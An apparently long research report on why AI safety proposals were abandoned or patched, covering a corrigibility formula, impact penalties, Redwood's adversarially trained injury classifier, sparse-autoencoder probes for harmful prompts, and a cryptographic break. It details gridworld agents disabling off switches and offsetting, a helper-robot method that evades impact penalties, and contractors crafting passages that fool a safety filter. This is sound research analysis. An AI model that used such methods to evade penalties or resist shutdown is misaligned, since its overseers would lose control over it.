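Several readers had responded to the essays, but mostly to other parts of them. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), which endorsed the proposal, summarised the formula as empowerment multiplied by low impact. A commenter on the original essay pointed out that the similarity factor could stop a system from protecting its principal against manipulation by others. Harms agreed and called his version of the factor "obviously inadequate". Those criticisms were sound, but they concerned the half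 of the formula meant to prevent brainwashing, and the fatal error was in the other half. The reviewer who thought CAST underrated had paid little attention to the formula and doubted that formulas mattered much to how developers now build AI systems.

In June 2025, five months before the concession, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) turned the strategy into a research programme for large AI models. Potham and Harms wanted to train models ranging from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters and test whether corrigibility survived as the models became more capable. They presented the basin as a hypothesis, suggesting that a corrigible system might have its own reasons to become better at empowering its principal.

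One of their five training methods would reward models according to a formal measure of corrigibility, for which they cited Harms's 2024 work. Harms had warned that year that putting such measures at the heart of training a very capable system would be "a grave mistake". He had also said that his formula took too much computation to use at scale, so developers would have had to train on an approximation. A rough approximation might not have reproduced the flaw, but a more accurate one would have been more likely to.

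Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Harms a month before the concession, reported that essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal. There were no benchmarks or training runs, and Harms was asking for collaborators. So the strategy was untested, but probably no one had trained a model on the faulty formula before Harms withdrew it.

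## Impact penalties: a scheme patched after each counterexample

Harms withdrew his formula, but researchers working on impact penalties kept changing theirs between 2018 and 2020 to deal with a series of counterexamples.

An impact penalty lowers an agent's reward when it causes side effects, which are changes to the world that its task didn't require. Suppose programmers reward a robot for crossing a room quickly and forget to penalize it for breaking the vase in its path. The robot will break the vase if that is faster than going around it. Programmers can't list everything a robot might damage, so they want one general penalty to cover whatever they left out.

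Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state)

*d* measures how far the current state is from the baseline state, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. A robot making an omelette should still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, but it shouldn't break a vase just to save one step.

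### Relative reachability

Some earlier methods checked only whether the agent could still get back to the state it started from. Once the agent has broken one vase it can't, so breaking a hundred more costs nothing extra. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, depends on how many states the agent has put out of reach:

*d* = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

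Here *R*(*x*, *s*) is the reachability of state *s* from state *x*. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get from *x* to *s* and 0 if it can't. A discounted version assigns lower values to states that take longer to reach.

Suppose a room has ten squares and one vase, which may be intact or broken. That makes 20 states, and an agent that has left the vase alone can reach all of them. After breaking it, the agent can reach only the ten states with a broken vase, so *d* is 10/20 = 0.5. With two vases there are 40 states. Breaking one vase leaves 20 within reach, so *d* is 0.5, and breaking both leaves 10, so *d* is 0.75.

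### Sushi, a vase and the choice of baseline

The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a simple simulated world of squares, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. This baseline penalises the agent when the person eats the sushi, because that is an irreversible change, even though the agent did not cause it. The agent therefore took the sushi off the belt, which the researchers call interference.

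Designers can remove this incentive by comparing the world with how it would have looked if the agent had never acted. Under this "inaction baseline", the person eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Stuart Armstrong, who invented utility indifference, co-wrote a proposal of this kind in 2017.

The inaction baseline caused a different failure. In another gridworld, the agent earned 50 for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it fell off the end and broke. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, an intact vase counted as a side effect and was penalized at every step. If the penalty is 1 per step and the agent rescues the vase on the second of 20 steps, leaving it off the belt adds about 18 points of penalty, while putting it back adds only a few. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna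 and colleagues call offsetting.

The simplest version of relative reachability avoids this problem, because an agent with an intact vase can still reach every state with a broken one. Versions that also penalise reversible changes have the same problem.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third option, the stepwise inaction baseline. At each step, it compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, at the moment of the rescue, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. Turner and colleagues saw it as an advantage that doing nothing is never penalized.

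### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues also changed the penalty to measure changes in the agent's ability to pursue many different goals. They expected designers to notice and correct mistakes in a reward function, but a correction doesn't help if the agent has already broken something needed for the corrected goal. An agent that can still pursue many different goals can probably still pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it.

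Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the most the agent could earn on that goal if it took action *a* now and then pursued nothing else. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the agent's reward for an action is

*R*(*a*) − λ × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(∅)| ÷ Σ*Q*ᵢ(∅)

Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing. An action that changes these values to 10, 3 and 5 shifts them by 0 + 3 + 1 = 4, out of a total of 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty is 0.67 × 4/20 ≈ 0.13.

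The formula penalises both increases and decreases in the agent's ability to pursue goals, because a penalty on decreases alone would not deter the agent from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, disabling the switch raises its ability to pursue almost any goal.

The stepwise baseline had trouble with delayed effects. In one example from Turner and colleagues, the agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is staying on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next. The difference is only 1, so the penalty is small even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent stays on. Turner and colleagues patched this with rollouts, which simulate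 several steps of inaction after each choice before comparing the results. The agent is then still on in one branch and off in the other, so the penalty is large.

They compared the variants in five gridworlds, using randomly generated auxiliary goals.

| Version | Avoids pushing a crate into a corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off switch alone | Avoids offsetting | Avoids interference |
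|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalising decreases only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline without rollouts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline with rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

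Five random goals were enough for AUP in the crate world. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used their stepwise baseline and penalised increases, so most of AUP's lead came from those choices. In a revised version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues adopted that baseline and extended the rollouts to cover every later step, since comparing outcomes at a single moment misses later effects. Agents using either measure then avoided interference and offsetting. These results were close to a best case, because Krakovna and colleagues tuned β separately for each test, using a performance score that the agent couldn't see.

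They did not claim a complete solution, and they described a case that still failed. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car makes no difference, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it. A baseline of "keep following the road" would help, but they saw no easy way to define such a baseline for every task.

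### A helper that leaves the agent's measured power unchanged

Because the stepwise baseline assigns zero penalty to doing nothing, it allowed a more serious counterexample, which Armstrong (2020) described in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A robot earns a reward when it, or any other robot, steps on a blue button. A red button stands for power that the designers don't want the robot to gain. The only auxiliary goal is worth 1 when any robot first steps on the red button, and the penalty tracks how well the robot could achieve that goal.

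With a discount factor of 0.9, the auxiliary goal is worth 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 to an agent that starts eight moves from the red button. The shortest route to the blue button passes right beside the red one, where the auxiliary goal is worth 0.9. Each step towards the red button raises this value compared with standing still, so by the time the agent is beside it, the penalties total 0.9 − 0.43 = 0.47. With a high enough penalty weight, the agent would avoid that route.

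The agent can instead build a second robot from parts lying nearby:

1. It assembles the helper without legs. Its own fastest way to the red button is still to walk there, so the auxiliary goal is still worth 0.43 and the penalty is zero.
2. It programs the helper to do nothing for two turns and then pursue the blue button however it likes.
3. It attaches the legs. For the next two turns the helper can't get in the way, so if the agent set off for the red button it would arrive just as soon as before. The value is still 0.43 and the penalty is still zero.
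4. From then on the agent stands still. Its action is now the same as the baseline action, so the penalty is zero whatever the helper does.

The helper can now gather any amount of power. The corrected shutdown agent of 2015 also failed through its subagents, but only because it had no incentive to make them obedient. Here the agent gains by making a helper it doesn't control.

Rollouts help only partly. If they simulate some policy other than inaction, the agent can program the helper to protect the agent's position only while the agent follows that policy. Since the agent is actually doing nothing, the helper can do as it pleases. If the rollouts simulate inaction, the helper can't tell the simulation from reality. An exchange in *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* concludes that the penalty then works like the older inaction baseline, starting from the moment the agent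 creates the helper.

That baseline restrains the helper a little. In the example, an agent that must stay at least eight moves from the red button has to take a 28-turn detour, which makes the blue button worth 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05. A helper can take the short route in nine turns. If building the helper takes five turns, the blue button is worth 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23. When the helper is standing beside the red button, the agent is still eight moves away, so its measured power is still 0.43.

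This works only if the helper ignores the agent's orders. If it obeyed, the agent could tell it to step on the red button, and the agent's measured power would rise to 0.9. The helper also can't press the button, because the agent could then achieve the auxiliary goal by waiting. So a penalty meant to stop the agent from having a power now only stops the helper from using it.

Armstrong concludes in *Subagents and impact measures* that helpers let an agent become stronger, but not weaker, than such a penalty allows. He thought this undermined AUP much more than relative reachability, since AUP is supposed to limit an agent's power and relative reachability is supposed to keep states within reach. Relative reachability still works against a helper if it uses the inaction baseline, but not if it uses the stepwise baseline, which had fixed offsetting.

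He had not proved that an agent could always build a suitable helper. With many auxiliary goals, the agent would have to keep the value of every one roughly constant. But he had built such a helper in a toy world, and he expected a superintelligent agent to be able to do the same. He also thought the flaw was broader than helpers, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, and an agent can evade it by restricting its own future actions. A robot that disabled its ability to turn while walking could go straight past the red button without ever gaining the power to step on it.

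### Was the flaw fatal?

Turner replied three days later. He accepted that a sufficiently capable agent could game the 2019 formula in a rich enough environment, and proposed replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal. An agent gathers power in order to get more of its own reward, he reasoned, so the penalty should fall on becoming better able to get it. After several further changes, his penalty was

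λ × max(*V*(after acting) − *V*(after waiting), 0) ÷ (*V*(now) − *Q*(waiting))

*V* is the most reward the agent could get on its own goal from a given point, and *Q*(waiting) is the most it could get if it first did nothing for a step. In the off-switch gridworld, an agent with this penalty disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less. The 2019 version without rollouts disabled it at any λ up to 1.

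Turner published Armstrong's answer in the same post. Suppose the agent can finish a helper in five turns. It programs the helper to hold the agent still for one turn if finished on time, and to start work immediately if finished a turn late. The helper starts work on turn seven either way, so continuing to build is worth the same as pausing, and the penalty is zero. Once the helper exists, the agent does nothing and incurs no penalty.

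Turner agreed that the problem was real but didn't think it was fatal, because earlier problems that people said doomed AUP had all turned out to be fixable design choices. He appealed to Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after *n* successes in *n* attempts, the probability of another success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After four successful repairs in four attempts, the fifth would have a 5/6 chance of working. The rule fits poorly here because it treats all the problems as equally hard, and the helper had survived every repair so far. Turner acknowledged that the helper's survival was evidence of a harder problem, but thought it was weak evidence.

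Krakovna counted the helper as another fault of the stepwise baseline and listed it with the winding road. She was more critical of Turner's revised formula. An AI system that earns its reward by designing viruses in a laboratory might let one escape and cause a pandemic. If the pandemic didn't help it design more viruses, the revised formula would penalise the system for reading biology textbooks but not for the pandemic. She objected that the formula couldn't avoid side effects even in principle, and suspected that its many adjustments hid further problems.

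### What repeated patching did to the claim

Each formula was precise enough to refute, and critics generally did so with a world of a few dozen squares. Counterexamples couldn't refute the idea behind the formulas, because its supporters were still deciding what it covered. By 2020 Turner described it as having an agent pursue its goal without becoming more able to pursue it. He compared this to telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Rohin Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours or switch to a better source of steel, and said he didn't know what the instruction meant.

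The penalty's purpose also shifted. In 2018 and 2019 it was meant to stop agents from breaking vases and blocking corridors. After Armstrong's counterexample, Turner's main concern for highly capable systems was the pursuit of power, and his new formula no longer protected vases, which made it closer to a replacement than a patch. Turner still expected the version with random goals to be useful for less capable systems, and he gave a 65% chance that some form of AUP would solve side effects across a very wide range of real tasks.

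Shah had argued that no impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an agent do something useful. If he was right, the effort was over. Turner was one person who had spent two months on the formula, and he thought it was far too early to give up. But none of the three researchers seems to have said which failure would make them stop.

The researchers stopped working on impact penalties for other reasons. Turner had planned to start with a very large λ and lower it until the agent did something helpful. In 2020 he already doubted that this approach would restrain advanced AI, because competing developers would be tempted to lower λ too far or drop the penalty, and one developer doing so could be enough for disaster. He valued the research more for clarifying what power and impact are, which was also the emphasis of his 2021 interview with Filan.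 Krakovna later agreed that impact measures weren't very useful for alignment apart from clearing up confusion, and said she had moved on. Her later work included the 2023 result on trained agents that resist shutdown. Armstrong turned to concept extrapolation, the problem of how an AI system should extend human concepts to unfamiliar situations. In October 2024, Turner was still fond of the work but found its intended uses quaint, since AI had developed through language models rather than the game-playing agents he had imagined.

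Other researchers still use the formula as a component. The fourth of Nayebi's five scores, for avoiding irreversible effects, is a version of AUP that uses the agent's beliefs about a world it can't fully observe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with arbitrary scoring functions and sets λ by adjusting it while the system runs, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for keeping error rates within a chosen limit. The guarantee covers the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, so it suits mistakes that people can notice, count and survive, such as a broken vase, better than the single takeover Turner had wanted to prevent.

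## Two methods marked down by their own teams after tests

Armstrong defeated an impact penalty with a helper robot in a small simulated world, and anyone could check the result by redoing the arithmetic. Experiments are seldom that conclusive. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lowered its assessment of a filter it had trained to catch descriptions of injury. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind stopped prioritising sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into readable features. Neither team had shown that its method couldn't work, so each had to decide how much weight to give a disappointing result.

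### A filter that was never supposed to fail

Redwood was interested in settings where a single mistake could be catastrophic. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used injuries in fiction as a stand-in for catastrophe. Paul Christiano, one of debate's inventors, proposed the project. The system read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to describe anyone being injured or an existing injury getting worse. The choice of injuries was arbitrary, but non-experts could recognise a failure and small models could do the task reasonably well. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, Ziegler described the hope of training a generator so that "it never does that, no matter what inputs it's given".

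The method was adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model fail, training the model on them, and searching again. Ordinary training may never include the inputs that cause the rarest failures, and so leave those failures uncorrected.

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters proposed a sentence, and a much smaller classifier estimated the probability that the sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a strict threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the language model proposed another. Redwood trained the first classifier on about 166,000 examples labelled by contractors, and treated "unsure" labels as "injurious".

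Contractors then tried to write passages describing injuries that the classifier would accept. A language model paraphrased the successful ones, and in the last stage contractors used software that suggested changes. This added about 19,000 training examples. Redwood let contractors submit sentences that the language model would hardly ever write, because it expected that a powerful misaligned system might one day search deliberately for gaps in the filter.

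### Two or three misses, and a doubling

Redwood found that it could reject a third of the proposed sentences with a negligible effect on the quality of the stories. To measure reliability, the team collected 100,033 new passages, and people judged 2,447 of them (2.4%) injurious. Each version of the classifier missed two or three of these. After filtering, the failure rate was about 0.003% with the first classifier and 0.002% with the last.

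Nearly all of that improvement came from the first classifier and its strict threshold, before any adversarial training. The best and worst versions differed by one passage. A classifier that missed five such passages on average would miss two or fewer in about one test in eight, so the test is too small to distinguish the versions.

Redwood also measured how long contractors needed to find a failure.

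| | First classifier | After all the adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the software | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the effort needed for an attack. The later classifiers also resisted most of the examples that had fooled earlier ones, and the failures that contractors still found seemed somewhat milder. Ziegler and colleagues report a tenfold speed-up from their software in an informal experiment, but the table shows it saving only about 35% to 40% of a contractor's time.

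An attacker can search for failures deliberately, so a failure rate of 0.003%, or about one sentence in 33,000, is less safe than it sounds. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the first classifier through random sampling would have cost about $10,000 in labelling, while a contractor with the software could find one for about $8.

A reader of Redwood's announcement raised this objection at the time. The reader had hoped for a method that made attacks harder by many orders of magnitude, and thought a single doubling hardly counted as robustness. Ten such doublings would turn 20 minutes into about 340 hours, but the reader expected the first to be much easier to achieve than the rest. A member of the team replied that the team had made real progress but had hoped for more.

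### Redwood's second account

In September 2022 Ziegler, posting as dmz, wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project "fell well short" of its target. Adversarial training had neither reduced the random failure rate nor eliminated flagrant failures. He said the announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of what it had accomplished. Redwood added a notice saying so to the top of the announcement.

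The post also reported new tests. Nate Thomas of Redwood spent about 40 minutes using the software to write a passage in which a character dies instantly from a gruesome injury. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. With the threshold at an ordinary 50%, the classifier accepted more than 99% of a held-out set of passages that contractors had written with the software, although people had judged most passages of this kind to be injurious. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks, which wouldn't help against a different style.

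One commenter gave Thomas's passage to GPT-3, a much larger model. GPT-3 missed the injury when asked directly but found it when told to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that he had built the passage to fool one particular classifier, so a fair test of another model would measure how quickly the same software could produce a passage that fooled that model.

dmz listed several decisions the team would change:

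- Redwood had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible. This encouraged borderline cases, so the training data contained few flagrant injuries.
- The team had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the software, so they could repeat a tactic that worked instead of looking for new ones.
- The classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand a sentence. Redwood was more worried about catastrophes that take skill to bring about, such as hacking a data centre, which a capable system can avoid by not attempting them. A larger classifier would have scored better without teaching the team much about those.

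Redwood withdrew its claim of success but didn't claim to have shown that adversarial training fails, because the result had so many possible explanations. It still considered the method one of the most promising routes to high-stakes reliability. Rubi Hudson, who later wrote *Corrigibility Transformation*, asked why the project was over if the team knew what to fix. Ziegler answered that the fixes would mean starting almost from scratch, and that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks that a computer can check.

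The team based its verdict on its own tests. Redwood's announced results already included the doubling, so critics could only change how the team interpreted them. They may well have done so, since the objection came before the second account and Ziegler thanks several outsiders for detailed feedback on that account. One of them, Oliver Habryka, later called the project reasonable and praised the team for admitting that it had overstated its results.

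The classifier is now a historical example. By 2025, a simple detector at Google DeepMind could identify harmful requests almost perfectly, even when they were disguised in unfamiliar ways, though it was tested on a fixed set of prompts and not against people trying to defeat it.

### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

That detector was meant only as a point of comparison for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). When a language model processes text, it represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. An SAE learns a dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each list from a few of them. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga explains that each dictionary entry is meant to stand for a concept the model uses. The DeepMind team came across one entry that responded to question marks.

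Sam Marks, who had used SAEs in his own research, thought many people valued them as a step towards "enumerative safety". This is a plan to make AI systems safe by accounting for everything inside them, which would require the dictionary to be complete and accurate.

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check a dictionary against, so researchers had relied on indirect measures, such as how easily another model could explain the entries. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind point out that an SAE could score well on this measure if it had thousands of readable entries that it seldom used and relied mostly on a few unreadable ones. They chose instead to test SAEs on detecting whether a user's prompt had harmful intent, a useful task with a strong competing method.

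The competing method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight fitted to labelled examples, adds up the results, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. A sparse probe does the same with a handful of SAE entries instead of the activations. The team expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought the sparse probe might do better on unfamiliar kinds, since a few meaningful entries leave less room for learning accidental patterns.

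They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts given to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Some of the harmful prompts came with one of four jailbreaks, additions meant to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those that quoted a harmful request and asked only how many words it contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets and used two jailbreaks that the team had held back. The team classified prompts as harmful based on what the user wanted, whether or not the model refused.

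The first row below gives the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The other rows show how much performance dropped when a linear probe used only an SAE's reconstructions of the activations.

| | Training prompts | New prompts of familiar kinds | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
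| Drop with the original SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Drop with an SAE trained further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The SAEs had discarded information that mattered for unfamiliar prompts but hardly at all for familiar ones. A sparse probe that used one dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training prompts. With about 20 entries, it fitted them and handled new prompts of the same kinds, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half the gap between them and the linear probe.

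The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. The question-mark entry was surprisingly good at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, which led the team to discover that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other giveaways before comparing the methods. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data, so the scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

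### What the DeepMind team gave up

Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". They also based their decision on other people's projects, in which SAEs had done poorly at other kinds of detection, at making a model forget information and at steering its behaviour. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods.

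Some of the other evidence was not entirely independent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with standard methods on many datasets, and two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also signed the DeepMind post. The paper reports that SAEs sometimes won on a single dataset, but that adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement, and that simple methods could find accidental patterns in data about as well as SAEs could. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers allowed that some future kind of SAE might be useful even if current ones were not.

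The DeepMind team couldn't say which faults were fundamental and which might be fixable. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, which would make it hard to capture even with a perfect dictionary. The SAEs might have missed or distorted the relevant concepts. Or they might have learned accidental patterns as well as meaningful ones, and nothing would make a sparse probe favor the meaningful ones.

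By the end, the team was less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task. A commenter argued that it shouldn't, because a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept when given clean labelled examples of it, and the activations an SAE rebuilds can't contain more information than the originals. The commenter suggested a test based on the model's behaviour instead of a human category, such as predicting partway through a prompt whether the model will refuse.

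Smith and colleagues gave up hope that SAEs would transform interpretability and paused their own research on improving them. They still recommended SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour, and said they might resume the research if somebody made progress on the main faults.

### The case for keeping the tool

Marks agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model should change their minds, though he had never counted on one himself. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate understanding should already help somewhat.

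He expected most of its value to come from cases where no available data can isolate the unwanted thinking. His example resembles the imitator in ARC's vault: a model that reports what people already believe is hard to distinguish from one that reports its own beliefs. Training a linear probe to tell them apart requires labelled examples, which people may not have. Marks and his co-authors had used SAEs to stop a classifier from relying on gender without any examples labelled by gender. He conceded that deleting certain words also worked well, so the task had been easier than he thought. Another commenter doubted that suitable data would often be unavailable if developers put as much effort into collecting it as into interpretability.

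In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data made from known features, so that they had a correct answer to check against. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. This is strong evidence against trusting an SAE to list every feature in a model, if real activations are at least as hard to decompose as the artificial data. It is weaker evidence against Marks, who doesn't need a complete list.

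agarriga calls the reaction against SAEs an overcorrection. In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) accept that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts people already have in mind, but argue that they are especially good at discovering ones nobody thought to look for. That fits DeepMind's experience, since the team was looking for harmful intent and did not know about the question marks. But Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries with simpler tools, so researchers still have to show that SAEs have an advantage there. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's value to finding problems nobody had anticipated.

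## What made a break count

Some flaws led authors to withdraw a claim, while others that were just as real led only to another version of the scheme.

| Scheme | Proposed | Broken, challenged or marked down | What its authors conceded | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | 2010, by Armstrong | 2015, by Armstrong and three co-authors | The design doesn't solve the shutdown problem | Many repairs, none meeting all five original requirements |
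| Off-switch game | 2016, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | 2017, by Carey, for robots with faulty models | Nothing new, since they had stated their conditions at the start | More work on assistance games |
| Debate | 2018, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei | 2020, by Barnes and Christiano | Debate can't verify everything a model knows, and they had no fix | New protocols with added assumptions |
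| Impact penalties | 2018 and 2019, by Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues | 2018 to 2020, by the same researchers and Armstrong | The counterexamples worked, but Turner thought none was fatal | Repeated patches, until the researchers moved on |
| Power formula in CAST | 2024, by Harms | 2025, by Harms | An agent that maximised it would ruin the world | Harms dropped the formula and kept the strategy |
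| Injury classifier | 2022, by Redwood | 2022, by Redwood | The project fell well short of its target | Redwood ended the project but still favoured the method |
| Sparse autoencoders | Before 2025, by various researchers | 2025, by a DeepMind team | They were not the big step forward the team had hoped for | The team paused its work on improving them |

In this report, a break counts if it made an author give up a claim about what a scheme could achieve. That happened with utility indifference, debate and the CAST formula. Redwood also withdrew a claim, but the claim was only that one project had succeeded.

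### Five explanations

A break might count because the claim was precise enough to refute, or because anyone could check the break. It might have to refute the claim itself rather than a declared assumption. Perhaps no patch was available without unacceptable drawbacks. Or perhaps the break counted because an author of the scheme took part in it.

| | Precise claim | Checkable break | Hit the claim itself | No acceptable patch | Author took part | Claim withdrawn |
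|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for subagents | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, in 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| CAST formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Harms's view | Yes | Yes |
| Off-switch game | Yes | Yes | No | None needed | No | No |
| Impact penalties | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Injury classifier | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Only the claim of success |
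| Sparse autoencoders | No | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Yes | No, but marked down |

Precision made some schemes easy to break. The 2015 correction and Harms's formula each fit on one line, so critics could test them on a coin toss or a world with two value systems. But the off-switch theorem and the impact penalties were just as precise, and their authors kept working on them. Precision doesn't explain debate either, because its theorem still holds. Barnes and Christiano gave up only the hope that trained models could come close to the behavior it describes, and nobody had specified how close.

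Breaks that were easy to check didn't always count. Turner accepted Armstrong's helper robot as a real counterexample but carried on. Carey's objection was just as easy to check, but it did not end work on assistance games. The concession on debate rested partly on arguments that outside experts had not systematically checked.

Carey's objection challenged the assumption that the robot reasons correctly, not the theorem. Almost any design can fail if somebody builds it wrongly, so an objection of this kind gives researchers little reason to abandon one scheme for another.

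Authors choose which assumptions to declare, so an objection that falls outside them can still matter. Carey's objection was central for anyone who wanted a shutdown button as a safeguard against programmers' mistakes. The 2018 debate proof openly assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so Barnes and Christiano could have replied that obfuscated arguments lay outside it. They conceded anyway, because they wanted a method for models that people could actually train.

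The three withdrawals differ from the impact penalties in having no patch, but only if one accepts the authors' own view of which drawbacks a patch may have. Harms rejected the obvious repair to his formula because of its side effects, while Turner accepted a new formula that no longer protected vases. If Harms had tolerated side effects as Turner did, he might have published several more formulas. A patch can also appear long after a failure is described. Taylor's causal indifference avoided both of the 2015 failures a year after Soares and colleagues had described them, though it gave up part of the fifth requirement.

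Each of the three withdrawals involved one of the scheme's authors, but so did finding faults with impact penalties and both sets of tests. Sometimes people become authors because they found the flaw, as did the three who joined the prover-estimator paper after correcting its main theorem.

All three withdrawn schemes had a break that undermined the claim itself and left no acceptable patch, while neither of the schemes that survived a worked counterexample had such a break. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because five yes-or-no explanations allow 32 combinations and there are only seven cases, so a combination could fit by chance. Anyone filling in the table also already knows how each case ended, which could bias their answers.

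### A cryptographic scheme broken in an hour

Cryptographers settle such questions faster, because they agree beforehand on what a break is. SIKE (Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation) was designed to let two computers agree on a secret key over a public line, and to resist attacks by quantum computers. Its designers submitted it in November 2017 to a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. SIKE used a scheme called SIDH, which two of the designers had introduced in 2011.

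In SIDH, each side chooses a secret map from a public starting curve to another curve. It publishes that second curve and where the map sends certain agreed points, because the other side needs those to finish the calculation. An attacker breaks the scheme by recovering the secret from this public information. The designers published four parameter sets, each aimed at one of NIST's security levels, so anyone could see what an attack had to do.

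Microsoft (2021) also offered prize money in a public challenge, launched on 9 June 2021, to solve two deliberately small versions of the problem. Two researchers solved the smaller one by October. This did not harm SIKE, because the solved version used a 182-bit prime and the smallest real parameter set used a 434-bit one. In July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round.

On 30 July 2022, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) showed how to work out the secret map from the published points. That evening, a forum user posted the running times from the paper's first version, all for a single processor core, in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022).

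| Target | Intended strength | Time to break |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Microsoft challenge | Below any real parameter set | About 4 minutes |
| Larger Microsoft challenge, worth $50,000 | Below any real parameter set | About 6 minutes |
| SIKEp434 | Level 1 | About 62 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | Level 2 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | Level 3 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | Level 5 | 20 hours 37 minutes |

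Castryck and Decru later cut the time for SIKEp434 to about ten minutes. Other people could also run the attack. Two days after the preprint appeared, Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, offered to demonstrate it on the $50,000 challenge in under five minutes. By 8 August, *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* (Pope, 2022) had described a second implementation in different software. Microsoft has given both 22 July and 14 September 2022 as the date Castryck and Decru claimed the prize.

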